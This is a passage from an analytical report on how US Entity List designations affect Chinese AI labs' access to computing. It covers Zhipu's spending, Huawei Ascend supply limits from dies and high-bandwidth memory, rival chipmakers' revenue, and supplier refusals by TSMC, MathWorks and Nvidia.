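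Zhipu's accounts show no sign of a shortage after the listing. The table compares the first half of 2025, almost all of which followed the listing, with the first half of 2024.

| Spending (million yuan) | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing services for customers' use of its models | 8.5 | 35.8 | 324% |
| All research and development | 859 | 1,595 | 86% |

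Zhipu attributed the longer-term growth in its research spending partly to buying much more computing from other companies. These figures measure spending rather than chip-hours, so higher prices could explain some of the increase. But even if the price of computing had doubled, Zhipu would still have bought about twice as much to serve customers. It also released GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, six months after BIS listed the company.

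eWEEK's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* states the more familiar view that listing limited Zhipu's access to some US technologies and suppliers. Both accounts can be true. The listing took away legal options that Zhipu was hardly using, because it could rent. The figures do not separate Nvidia from Chinese chips, so they cannot establish which kind Zhipu rented after January 2025. They do make it hard to argue that the listing left the company without computing and so drove it to train GLM-Image on Ascends.

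### How many Chinese chips there are

Institutes that do want Chinese accelerators compete for a limited supply. Huawei does not publish its output, and forecasts have varied widely. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for its whole Ascend range.

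Manufacturing is one limit. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC to make its chips, and SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips by repeating steps on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

High-bandwidth memory is the other limit. Each 910C needs two good dies and eight stacks of this memory, so

number of 910Cs = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8).

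The research company SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, could produce about 2 million suitable stacks in 2026. Combined with Huawei's target for dies, that gives

1.6 million ÷ 2 = 800,000 chips from the dies

2 million ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips from the memory.

On these figures, memory would limit output to less than a third of what the supply of dies would allow. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign memory and was developing its own, so actual output may well be higher. These are forecasts, not counts of what Huawei made in 2026.

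Even the low estimate of 250,000 chips is far more than an institute needs. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take 0.4 per cent of that output, and the 8,192 chips used in the largest published training runs would take about 3 per cent. National output is therefore large enough for any one institute to build a cluster. The institute's difficulty is getting its order filled ahead of companies that buy tens of thousands of chips and will order more later.

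No public figures show how Huawei divides its chips among customers, but published training runs give some indication. Huawei and China Telecom used about eight times as many Chinese chips as the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute or BAAI, though the institutes may have asked for less. Peng Cheng had twice as many as those two institutes in 2021, but it was Huawei's partner in the project. A close relationship with Huawei probably helps an institute more than being on the Entity List can hurt it, since Huawei is also listed and has no reason to turn a listed customer away.

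Smaller chipmakers give institutes an alternative to Huawei, and their sales are growing quickly. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reports that Moore Threads' revenue rose to 1.74 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and that Cambricon's more than doubled to about 6 billion. Global Times is a state newspaper, but the figures come from the companies' financial results. Cambricon credited its growth partly to leading financial and internet companies. Most large Chinese companies of that kind are not on the Entity List, which means much of the demand for Chinese chips comes from buyers that no listing has forced to switch.

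### The best case that listing matters

Listing probably has its largest effect through suppliers, because some refuse customers they could legally serve. TSMC's decision to drop Phytium in 2021 is the clearest example, and Nvidia's partner Shandong Yiran says its agreements bar sales to any customer on the US blacklist. A supplier loses little by turning away one laboratory, but an illegal sale made by mistake could lead to a large fine or the loss of its own access to American goods. Such refusals rarely become public, so the known cases may understate the effect.

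Software suppliers can be just as important. In June 2020, shortly after BIS listed Harbin Institute of Technology, the American company MathWorks cut off the university's access to MATLAB, a program engineers use for calculations and simulations. MathWorks needed a licence to supply new software or updates, but not for copies already installed, so ending all access may have gone further than the law required. Unlisted Chinese universities kept the program, so this is one of the few cases where the effect of listing on a university's computing is easy to see.

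Other suppliers' restrictions apply to Chinese customers in general. According to Stan, Nvidia told cloud companies in 2026 to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Five people told the Financial Times that Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction orally and only for new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. The instruction came before the US remote access rule of 19 November and can be tighter than that rule for small data centres. If the share is counted in chips, a company with 500 B200s could rent up to 245 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit, compared with about 333 under the US rule without a licence. For a company with 1,000 B200s, Nvidia's limit would be 490 and the US rule would be tighter.

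Nvidia's limit applies to Chinese customers whether or not they are listed, but it may hurt listed institutes more. A cloud company that can sell only part of its capacity to Chinese customers will prefer a large, reliable one such as Tencent to a research laboratory, particularly one whose listing raises legal concerns.

Listing also affects how an institute plans. The countrywide rules on the H20 and H200 changed several times within two years, so an unlisted laboratory could reasonably delay a difficult move to Ascend in the hope that Nvidia chips would become available again. A listed one has less reason to wait, because removal from the list requires a unanimous vote of the End-User Review Committee. This could plausibly persuade listed institutes to spend a year rewriting their software and switch sooner, but Shanghai AI Laboratory invested in Ascend without being listed, and Peng Cheng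 Laboratory had chosen Ascend by 2020.
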